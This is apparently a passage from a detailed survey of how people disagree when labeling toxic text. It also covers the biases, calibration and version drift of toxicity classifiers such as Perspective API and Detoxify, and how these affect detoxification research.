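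The size of the disagreements is more informative. Kumar and colleagues numbered the answers from 0 to 4 and calculated the variance of the five ratings of each comment,

*s*² = ¼ Σ (*rᵢ* − *r̄*)²,

where *rᵢ* is one person's rating and *r̄* is the average of the five. The median was 0.8, which is the variance when four people choose "Not at all toxic" and one chooses "Moderately toxic". For 7.5% of comments it was 3 or more. Four answers of "Not at all toxic" and one of "Extremely toxic" would give 3.2. So a typical comment caused a modest difference of opinion, and about one in thirteen caused a serious one.

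Participants agreed even less on their reasons. When all five found a comment toxic to some degree, they ticked the same set of reasons only 0.4% of the time. Exact matches are a strict test when people can tick several reasons, but agreement was also low on Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two people, with a median of 0.10. People who agree that a comment is toxic may therefore be objecting to different things in it.

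People also disagree about political comments. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, collected about 20 ratings for each of 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about what was offensive more than either group agreed with Republicans, but their kappa was 0.43, which is usually considered moderate. The annotators also guessed what the other groups would find offensive. They did not guess well, and Republicans were the least accurate. This is a problem for Perspective API's definition, which, if applied literally, requires annotators to guess how others would react.

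Conversations with chatbots are closer to the text that researchers score after an intervention. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. They excluded 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy, which together cover much more than toxicity. A single "yes" made that rater's overall rating "unsafe". About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

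In-house safety experts judged the same conversations and disagreed with the majority in 34% of cases. In 30%, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority did not, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied rules that the others did not know.

Having so many raters matters because small panels give unstable results. Suppose 40% of people would call a certain answer unsafe. The chance that most of a panel will call it unsafe is 32% with five raters and below 2% with 104.

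### Who objects to what

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues investigated which people object to which kinds of text. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five contained swearwords but insulted no group, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. The last five were in African American English (AAE), a family of rule-governed varieties of US English used mainly by Black Americans. Participants rated how toxic, hateful, disrespectful or offensive each post seemed to them, and how much so it could seem to anyone. The researchers averaged the two answers into an offensiveness rating. Participants separately rated how racist each post was.

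Participants also filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs came from social psychology and measured how far they agreed with claims such as the idea that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States. Traditionalism covered obedience, self-restraint and respect for elders and customs. Language purism was the belief that there is a proper way to use English. The table shows how some of these attitudes correlated with the offensiveness ratings. A dash marks a correlation that was not statistically significant.

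| Annotator's trait | Anti-Black posts | AAE posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | – | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.15 | – | 0.11 |

The correlation of −0.51 is large for a study of attitudes. Its square is 0.26, so scores on the racist-beliefs scale account for about a quarter of the variation in how offensive annotators found the anti-Black posts on average. Most annotators found these posts offensive, with an average rating of 3.85 out of 5 among Black annotators and 3.59 among white annotators.

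Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, and neither did annotators with different attitudes. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators and those with racist beliefs to rate the posts as more toxic. Annotators with more racist beliefs did tend to rate the posts as slightly more *racist* (a correlation of 0.09).

The second study was closer to ordinary annotation work. It had 173 participants and 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators with racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive. This time conservative and traditionalist annotators found AAE posts somewhat more offensive, but many of these posts also contained swearwords or reclaimed slurs, so it is hard to know whether they objected to the dialect or the words. The evidence that annotators' attitudes affect their ratings of AAE is therefore a good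 deal weaker than the evidence on anti-Black posts. (Whether classifiers penalise the dialect is a separate question.)

Sap and colleagues also ran the 571 posts through Perspective API to see whose ratings its scores resembled. They divided the annotators into those above and below the average on each scale. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of those low in them. The researchers suggest that Perspective API underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as annotators high in racist beliefs do.

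This result is very weak evidence on its own. The difference between the correlations has a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and it is one of many comparisons across scales and types of post. The ratings are of racism, which Perspective API's toxicity score is not meant to measure. Both correlations are low, so the scores did not closely match either group's ratings. A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it can't show whether one set is too low. Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot study, and it is best treated as a reason to do a larger one.

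### Annotators with a shared identity

If attitudes affect ratings, it might help to choose annotators who belong to the groups that comments are about. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues tested this idea at Google in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They formed three pools of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group of people who were neither. Each pool rated each of 25,500 Jigsaw comments five times. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, and another third mentioned LGBTQ people.

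The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. The gap was widest for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times the African American pool's. For insults, the control pool's odds were slightly higher than the African American pool's.

Averages can hide differences that cancel out. On about 12% of comments, each identity-based pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The identity-based pools' ratings were higher about as often as they were lower. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since any two groups of five people will sometimes differ by a point. But chance alone would not explain why 71% of the comments with gaps this large mentioned an identity, compared with about half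 of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from annotators in the group that a text targets with ratings from annotators outside it. The ratings differed significantly, and the direction of the difference depended on the group. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Group members may recognise a hostile allusion that outsiders miss, or a friendly use of a word that sounds hostile to outsiders.

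### How little demographics predict

Groups differ in what they find toxic, but knowing someone's group does little to predict their judgment. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, the odds that LGBTQ+ participants would call a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times those of other participants, after allowing for other traits. If someone who is not LGBTQ+ has a 30% chance of rating a comment that way, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ person has a 41% chance, so guesses based on this trait would often be wrong. The odds ratio was 1.84 for people to whom religion was very important, 1.48 for those who had been targets of similar comments, and only 1.13 for members of racial or ethnic minorities. People who had witnessed such comments aimed at others were less likely to call a comment at least moderately toxic, with an odds ratio of 0.78.

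Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, argue that most earlier analyses did not account properly for the structure of the data. Imagine that ten women and ten men each rate 100 comments. There are 2,000 ratings but only 20 people, and one unusually strict woman contributes 100 of the ratings. An analysis that treats all 2,000 as independent may mistake her strictness for a difference between women and men. The remedy is to give every annotator and every comment a baseline of their own:

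*r*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ + (effects of traits, wording and their combinations) + error,

where *r*ᵢⱼ is annotator *i*'s rating of comment *j*, *u*ᵢ is how strict the annotator is in general and *v*ⱼ is how toxic the comment seems in general.

Maurer and colleagues applied such a model to four collections of ratings, including the one from Kumar and colleagues. They considered up to 5,264 possible effects and used a method that shrinks small or uncertain ones towards zero. In two of the collections, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. In the samples from Kumar and colleagues' data, the only two with a consistently clear effect were whether annotators were happy to see the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These are nearly the same question as whether the comment is toxic, so they explain very little.

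Some combinations of an annotator's trait and a feature of the text did affect ratings. For example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. But when Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of one collection into two demographically similar halves that had rated the same comments, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method is conservative, and they used only about 16% of the data from Kumar and colleagues, so they may have missed some weak demographic effects.

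*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that annotators' ethnicity and gender are consistent causes of polarisation. It tests whether, when annotators split into opposing camps over a comment, the camps match social groups. This result is compatible with the previous one, although the two seem opposed. If women rate some comments higher than men do and others lower, gender can have no overall effect on ratings but still help to explain why particular comments are divisive. The annotator pools of Goyal, Rosen and colleagues showed much the same pattern.

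Even so, explaining part of a disagreement is much easier than predicting what one person will think. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotators' disagreement, warns against the ecological fallacy of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. Giving a model the annotators' demographics to better predict their ratings has had mixed results. A panel with the right proportions of each group is fairer than one without, but ten people chosen that way can still hold quite unusual opinions.

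### Reasons for a different answer

Demographics leave most disagreement unexplained, and some of it is unrelated to who the annotator is. Two people might label the same text differently for at least five reasons.

When annotators disagree about a comment, one of them may have answered by mistake. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. If five people have the same opinion of a comment and each has a 10% chance of clicking the wrong answer, all five will answer correctly only 59% of the time. Some of the disagreement on 85% of comments must come from such mistakes, but separating them from stable opinions takes repeated ratings and a statistical model.

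People may disagree because the text is ambiguous. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked three annotators per language to describe what Reddit comments implied. The annotators of the English comments then reviewed their disagreements on 47 comments that all three considered to have a toxic implication. On some questions, they had chosen identical answers for only about a third of these comments. They corrected errors and set aside cases where different answers were equally right. For example, if a comment criticized both Turkey's president and his government, one annotator might have recorded the first criticism and another the second. After these changes, they agreed at least 72% of the time on every question, and most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible readings. The annotators were judging their own work and may have been generous, but apparent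 disagreement clearly includes much that is not a difference of opinion.

Annotators may lack the context they need to judge a comment. "I'm going to kill you" can be a threat from a stranger or a joke between friends playing a game. Kumar and colleagues showed annotators each comment on its own, which is how classifiers receive comments, and acknowledge that this makes sarcasm and jokes hard to recognise. Schouten and colleagues showed their annotators the conversation around each comment, but the annotators still disagreed about whether a comment might be toxic. Their average kappa was only 0.42, ranging from 0.32 to 0.60 across six languages. An annotator who reads 20 tokens of GPT-2's output has less context, since there is no conversation and no speaker whose intentions could settle whether the text is toxic.

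Annotators may define toxicity differently. Before their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic. Of the 79 usable answers, about 60% mentioned insults or demeaning language, a third mentioned racism or attacks on identity, and 19% mentioned profanity. When people were asked about "hateful" comments instead, 12% mentioned profanity. Judging by what came to mind first, most people's definitions would not cover friendly swearing.

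Finally, the annotators may have different values. Two people can both define toxicity as disrespect, understand a remark about Black doctors the same way, and still disagree about whether it is disrespectful. The correlations with racist beliefs are the clearest evidence of this. Xu and Jurgens also cite Sandri and colleagues, who sorted disagreements about offensive language into carelessness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found subjectivity the most common.

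Better procedures can reduce careless mistakes, supply context and clarify definitions, but they cannot settle a difference in values. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how Americans judge political images, Sirotkina (2026) similarly distinguishes disagreement that better design can resolve from disagreement that comes from people's identities. She adds that the two kinds lie on a continuum and that a single judgment often involves both.

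### Rules or opinions

How much annotators disagree also depends on their instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes two approaches. *Descriptive* annotation asks annotators for their own beliefs, as an opinion survey would. *Prescriptive* annotation asks them to apply one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. A researcher who wants to know what people consider hateful needs descriptive annotation, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive annotation.

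If the guidelines say that every slur is toxic, an annotator who labels a friendly use of one as non-toxic has made a mistake, but under descriptive instructions the same label is valid. If five annotators apply a rule in the same way, their agreement shows that the rule is clear, but not that they or anyone else thinks it is right.

*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that data for training classifiers should ideally be prescriptive, because a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers needs consistent examples. It also describes an alternative system whose scores reflect how many annotators would consider a text hateful. Perspective API is somewhere between the two, because its definition is prescriptive but its labels preserve the spread of opinion. A low score could mean that a text does not meet the definition of toxicity or that few annotators objected to it, and one can be true without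 the other.

Some studies asked raters for their personal opinions and others gave them a definition, which makes the studies' figures hard to compare. Kumar and colleagues and Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues used Perspective API's definition, and candidates had to score at least 75% on a 50-question test that showed them an explanation after each mistake. The test avoided ambiguous examples about the identity groups in question, but it probably still excluded people with unusual ideas of toxicity and led the rest to think alike. This may partly explain why the average differences between the pools were so small.

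### Where to draw the line, and which text is worse

For anyone who wants to interpret a lower score, one more distinction matters. Annotators may agree on which of two texts is worse but draw the line for "toxic" at different points, which is a threshold disagreement. Or they may disagree about which text is worse, which is a ranking disagreement. Take the remarks "That was a damn good film" and "Women are too emotional to run a company", and three imaginary readers who rate them from 0 to 10:

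| Reader | Film remark | Remark about women | Calls a text toxic from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 6 | 5 | Only the remark about women is toxic |
| Sam | 1 | 6 | 7 | Neither is toxic |
| Tess | 6 | 3 | 5 | Only the film remark is toxic |

Ruth and Sam disagree about the threshold for calling a remark toxic, and Ruth and Tess disagree about how to rank the remarks. A label that records the share of annotators who called a remark toxic cannot distinguish these two kinds of disagreement, because each remark gets one vote out of three, or 0.33.

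If readers disagreed only about thresholds, each text would have a single position *s* on a shared scale, and reader *i* would call it toxic whenever *s* ≥ *t*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ is that reader's threshold. Lowering *s* might not change every reader's verdict, but it could not make the text worse for anyone. That is no longer guaranteed when readers rank texts differently. If a model produces the film remark instead of the remark about women, the output is better for Ruth and Sam and worse for Tess, but the average label is unchanged.

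People differ in how strict they are, as the odds ratios for religion and for past experience of abuse suggest. Kumar and colleagues tried to measure how much of the disagreement could be explained by people having different cut-offs for toxicity. They used Perspective API's score as the common scale and looked for the cut-off that best separated the comments a participant wanted to see from the rest. A single cut-off for everybody was right 37% of the time, and personal cut-offs were right 68% of the time on average. Separate cut-offs for demographic groups hardly helped. Cut-offs by age group did best, at 44%, and cut-offs by political affiliation or LGBTQ+ status did not improve accuracy.

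Thresholds may matter less than these figures suggest. The researchers fitted each personal cut-off to a batch of only 20 or so comments, and the paper describes no test on comments outside that batch. Participants who wanted to remove nothing were automatically given the highest possible cut-off, which would almost always match their decisions. For another 22%, the best cut-off was zero, which hides everything. The single cut-off was also a poor basis for comparison. The researchers chose it using a measure that ignores how many harmless comments are correctly left alone, and a filter that hid nothing would have done much better. Even with personal cut-offs, about a third of the decisions were wrong. Disagreement about how to rank comments could explain some of those errors, but so could participants' slips and Perspective API's own mistakes.

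The best evidence that people rank posts differently is in the table of correlations from Sap and colleagues. Traditionalists, conservatives and language purists rated swearing as more offensive than other annotators did, and anti-Black posts as less offensive. If they were simply stricter, they would have rated both as more offensive. At the very least, they saw a smaller gap between the two kinds of post than others did.

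Most traditionalists may still have considered anti-Black posts worse than swearing, even though the gap in their ratings was smaller, because anti-Black posts got much higher ratings overall. The smaller gap could also come from people avoiding the ends of the rating scale, which would raise their ratings of mild posts and lower their ratings of severe ones. A direct test would measure how often two people rank the same two texts in opposite orders, but none of these studies reports that. They therefore provide only moderate, indirect evidence that people rank texts differently, and the share of total disagreement that comes from these differences is unknown.

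## What toxicity classifiers respond to besides toxicity

A toxicity classifier learns which word patterns tend to go with annotators' labels, and some of those patterns have little to do with toxicity. An artifact is a feature of a text that changes its score without changing how toxic it is. Researchers usually look for artifacts by changing one detail of a sentence and scoring it again. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), for example, "I hate Justin Timberlake" scores 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scores 0.69. Both sentences are equally hostile, so the difference of 0.21 must come from the name.

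### Identity terms

Jigsaw's own researchers documented the best-known artifact. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that early classifiers gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The training data were 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss their articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

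P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay").

In Dixon and colleagues' training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of comments overall. Of the comments they kept back for testing, 9.6% were toxic. If the training comments had the same mix, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), so a classifier using only the presence of that word would be right more often if it predicted "toxic". "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "homosexual" four times, while "heterosexual" was slightly rarer. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) describes the effect on single sentences. Toxicity classifiers predicted that "Some people are gay" is toxic and that "Some people are straight" is not.

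To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues wrote templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled them with about 50 identity terms. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term *t* they calculated the false positive rate FPRₜ, which is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier marks as toxic. They then added up the differences from the overall rate:

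Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

The sum would be zero if the classifier made this mistake equally often for every term. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that the worst-affected terms were no longer unusually common in toxic text, reduced the sum from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it (77.72). A single classifier's sum over 50 terms can't exceed 50, so these sums presumably cover all ten training runs of each version. In that case, the average difference per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 11. The classifier still told toxic comments from others just as well on ordinary text.

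Jigsaw built this remedy into Perspective API. Borkan and colleagues compared the first and sixth versions of its toxicity score. They used the same templates and calculated an AUROC for each term, which here is the probability that a harmless sentence with the term scored lower than a toxic sentence without it.

| Term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
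| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The first version did worse than chance on "homosexual", so the improvement is large. The improvement was smaller on real comments. On short comments, the classifier improved for most groups, but not on comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no extra examples. Most of the extra examples had been short, and the two versions differed much less when Borkan and colleagues included comments of every length.

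Removing the artifact completely is difficult because identity terms carry some information about whether a comment is toxic. In Jigsaw's 1.8 million comments, annotators labeled 28% of those about gay and lesbian people as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A comment's subject therefore helps a classifier predict toxicity on average, but relying on it leads the classifier to misjudge people who are just describing themselves. Jigsaw's documentation, which ModsysML's *Google* reproduces for users of a moderation tool, still warned that words such as "black", "muslim", "feminist", "woman" and "gay" sometimes raise the score.

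### African American English and friendly swearing

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compares Perspective API's toxicity scores for pairs of phrases. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which can mean the same thing in African American English (AAE), scored 95%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, and the same greeting with a reclaimed slur in place of "bro" scored 90%. Speakers of AAE understand all four phrases as harmless.

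The first pair also shows how Perspective API scored friendly swearing. The word that marks the dialect is also a mild swearword elsewhere, so we can't tell from this pair whether the dialect or the swearing raised the score. Some readers object to the word, but few of them would expect 95 people in 100 to call the sentence toxic.

Sap, Card and colleagues traced the problem to the labels in two widely used collections of tweets. They estimated from the vocabulary how likely each tweet was to be in AAE. This probability correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection marked as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English. For the label "abusive" in the second collection, the corresponding figures were 26%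 and 4.5%. The classifiers made these errors in addition to any bias already in the labels.

Perspective API's scores also correlated with AAE, at 0.31 and 0.45 in the same two collections. Among random tweets, the correlation was only 0.06, and the correlation with the author's self-reported race was 0.04. The first collection came from a search for terms in a hate-speech dictionary, which would bring in many disputed words. Dialect therefore seems to affect the scores of average tweets slightly and those of certain phrases very strongly.

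Annotators may mark these phrases as offensive because they don't recognise the dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets and three groups of annotators. One group saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet and its probable dialect, and a third saw the tweet and the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered "yes" about AAE tweets.

| What annotators saw | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
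|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the effect of dialect on "offensive to you". The tweets were identical, so the label partly depends on what annotators know about the speaker, and the classifier doesn't get that information. The size of the effect is less certain, because the second and third groups were told that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and some annotators may have answered accordingly. Three quarters of the annotators were white. Even with those instructions, close to a third of the answers were "yes".

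Detoxify, the open classifier used in several of the detoxification experiments, also scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", according to its documentation (quoted in Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). This is probably the most important artifact for detoxification experiments, because many of the interventions make swearwords rarer, and removing a single friendly swearword can lower a text's score by most of the scale.

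Toxicity classifiers can also flag comments that object to hate speech, since it is hard to denounce a slur without mentioning it. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reports a test by researchers from Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and two other universities. Perspective API correctly classified 15.6% to 18.4% of the sentences that denounced hate while quoting or referring to it. The researchers wrote these sentences to be difficult, so the error rate on ordinary comments would be lower.

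### German, Hindi and English

Scores also depend on the language. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports that a friendly test comment whose author spoke "as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

That example was a single sentence, but Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found the same tendency in German across several datasets, topics and translations. On average, a moderator with a fixed threshold would remove four times as many tweets in German as in their English translations. An earlier version of *Toxic Bias* (2023) also compared summaries of random Wikipedia articles, which have no obvious reason to be more toxic in German, and German again scored higher. This makes it unlikely that the gap arises because Germans are ruder on Twitter or because translation softens the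 original.

The error goes the other way in Hindi, where abuse can score too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ghosh and colleagues in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. One possible cause is that Jigsaw had fewer comments in some languages and, according to documentation that ModsysML copied, filled the gap with machine translations of labelled English comments. These translations may not contain the insults that people actually use. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot check such explanations because Jigsaw has not documented its annotators or data well enough.

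A language effect matters less within a single experiment than it does in a comparison of languages. If German raises every score by about the same amount, it raises the scores before and after an intervention alike, and the difference between them survives. The same is true of any artifact that the intervention leaves alone. (A share of continuations above 0.5 is more fragile, since a general upward shift changes which continuations are close to the line.)

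### Hostility that scores low

A classifier that relies on insults and swearwords finds few of those cues in a remark like the one about Black doctors. Hartmann and colleagues report an earlier audit's finding that Perspective API systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers need some background knowledge to recognise. They also cite a 2022 study in which the API detected antisemitism only at a very basic level.

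A study by Gervais and colleagues gives a figure for politics. They compared Perspective API's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of incivility. The measure was F1,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil and recall is the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A classifier would get this result if it caught a third of the uncivil tweets and only a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil. Political incivility and toxicity are different things, as Hartmann and colleagues stress, so this is better evidence against using the score to measure incivility than against the score itself.

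Classifiers can also miss open hostility. In the test that VentureBeat reported, Perspective API recognised just 66% of the hate speech that contained a slur. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) mentions earlier work in which replacing a few letters with symbols hid abuse from classifiers, although any reader would still have understood it.

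These misses affect before-and-after comparisons in two ways. If an intervention removes veiled contempt that never scored highly, the score will barely fall. If it turns an open insult into a polite one, the score may fall almost as far as if the insult had disappeared.

Much of this happens because Perspective API scored each text alone, without information about the speaker, the target or the rest of the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues add that it read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. Continuations of 20 tokens are too short to be affected by this limit.

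### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw's documentation describes the score as a probability. In its example, "You are an idiot" may score 0.8 because eight out of ten people would call it toxic. A GitHub user quoted this example and asked whether Detoxify's scores mean the same thing. This reading fits the usual training rule, and under it a score of 0.7 means that seven in ten readers would object, whether mildly or strongly.

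Hartmann and colleagues disagree, arguing that Jigsaw's toxicity score corresponds to no real-world quantity, whether severity, prevalence or agreement among annotators. Their main reason is that Jigsaw normalised the scores after training, using a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, according to technical documentation from 2017. Ordinary text contains far less toxicity.

The difference this makes can be large. Suppose the scores are correct probabilities for a collection that is half toxic. In another collection, where a share π of the texts is toxic, Bayes' rule turns a score *p* into the probability

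*q* = *p*π / [*p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)].

This assumes that the toxic texts in the two collections are alike, and that the non-toxic ones are too. If a tenth of the new texts are toxic (π = 0.1), a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 0.50 probability of being toxic, 0.7 to 0.21 and 0.5 to 0.10. A text that scores exactly 0.5, the usual threshold in research on language models, is then no more likely to be toxic than a text picked at random from the new collection.

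Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective API's scores directly against human judgments. They gave five trained annotators the API's definition of toxicity and 1,000 tweets to candidates in the 2017 British general election, spread evenly over its scale. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being labeled toxic by a majority of the annotators. This is close to the 0.21 above, but the match may be a coincidence, because these annotators rarely labeled tweets toxic. The strictest labeled 103 tweets toxic and the most lenient labeled 12. So even a correctly calibrated score would depend heavily on whose judgments researchers used to calibrate it.

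Their result is evidence against reading Jigsaw's "eight out of ten" literally, at least for tweets to politicians. The score is still of some use, because a randomly chosen toxic tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one 90% of the time. Vidgen and colleagues conclude that the scores rank texts sensibly but that the distances between scores mean little. For example, a text that scores 0.8 is not twice as likely to be abusive as one that scores 0.4.

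The meaning of a falling average depends on which of these accounts is right. On Jigsaw's account, the drop from 0.453 to 0.245 in Lee and colleagues' experiment means that a random reader would object to a random continuation about 25% of the time instead of 45%. If only the order of the scores is reliable, even the direction of a change in the average can be misleading. The table applies the formula above, with a tenth of the texts toxic, to a made-up model with two continuations.

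| | Scores | Average score | Probabilities of being toxic | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.14 |
| After | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.68, 0.01 | 0.35 |

The average score falls while the expected amount of toxicity more than doubles, because a change near the top of the scale affects expected toxicity much more than an equal change in the middle. This can't happen if no continuation's score rises, or if the share of scores above every threshold falls. Most of the successful interventions probably meet the second condition, but readers can check this only if the researchers publish the full distribution of scores, not just the average.

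Another weakness is that results depend on the choice of threshold. One candidate in Vidgen and colleagues' data, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7, so lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 multiplied the number of tweets counted as abusive by five. Jigsaw's documentation recommended thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9 to social scientists who study harassment. It advised machine-learning researchers to filter their data at 0.9 or 0.95, because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. The Probability of Toxicity metric uses a threshold of 0.5.

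### Rude and off-putting, or either

Perspective API's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions to annotators joined the two parts with "or", so either was enough for the label. The looser version had also appeared in public. Nieman Lab's 2017 report on the launch gave the definition with both parts, then quoted Jigsaw's president, who said Perspective compared comments with ones that people had called "toxic" or likely to make someone leave.

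Suppose two friends swear at each other over a card game and everybody at the table enjoys it. Their remarks are rude but drive nobody away, so they are toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. The labels cover every comment that meets the definition, but they also cover others, including a lot of harmless rudeness. When a paper quotes the definition and reports a lower score, the entire reduction may have come from text that the definition excludes.

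Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxicity generally drives people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations attracted more replies. This is a fair objection to treating the tendency to drive people away as a fixed property of a text. But it doesn't refute the definition, because the same quarrel can keep some people reading and make others leave.

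### When the same text gets a new score

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time, often without an announcement, and users could not choose an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) tested how this affected published results. They rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023; its original scores dated from 2020 or earlier. They report 49% fewer toxic prompts, although their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a drop of 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the top quarter of the toxicity scale, about 5,000 remained there.

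Retraining the classifier changed the scores of the same, unedited sentences. The new scores may well have been better, since retraining was partly meant to correct biases. But around half of the prompts that researchers still call "toxic" would not have counted as toxic by 2023.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of the 37 models in HELM, the Stanford test suite. HELM scored each model when it was added and kept the result, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective API. After rescoring, the share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many of the other moves were tiny. One model dropped two places when its share rose from 8.5% to 8.6%, partly because models in the middle of the table had such similar shares. The least toxic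 models stayed near the top.

The consequences for detoxification research are more serious. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had a published Expected Maximum Toxicity of 33.2% on non-toxic prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations a few months later, the figure was 23.6%. Rescoring alone produced a larger drop than Gehman and colleagues got on toxic prompts by banning a long list of swearwords and slurs. A researcher who scored a new method in 2023 and copied the older methods' results from their papers could have mistaken the change in scoring for an improvement from the new method.

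A simple precaution is to score all the outputs, old and new, at the same time. Drift then affects every method, although not always equally. After rescoring, UDDIA looked worse relative to its competitors and an older method called DAPT looked better. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' continuations with the scoring date, and that benchmarks include a fixed set of texts to rescore whenever a new model is evaluated. If those scores have changed, every earlier model needs rescoring too.

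### After Perspective API

From 2027 nobody will be able to take that precaution with Perspective API. Jigsaw explains the closure by saying that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with moving to another one. Researchers are still heavy users. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, of which 18 are general critiques. They sorted the other 223 by use:

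| Use of Perspective API | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to test or compare with others | 83 |
| To score the output or inputs of language models | 61 |
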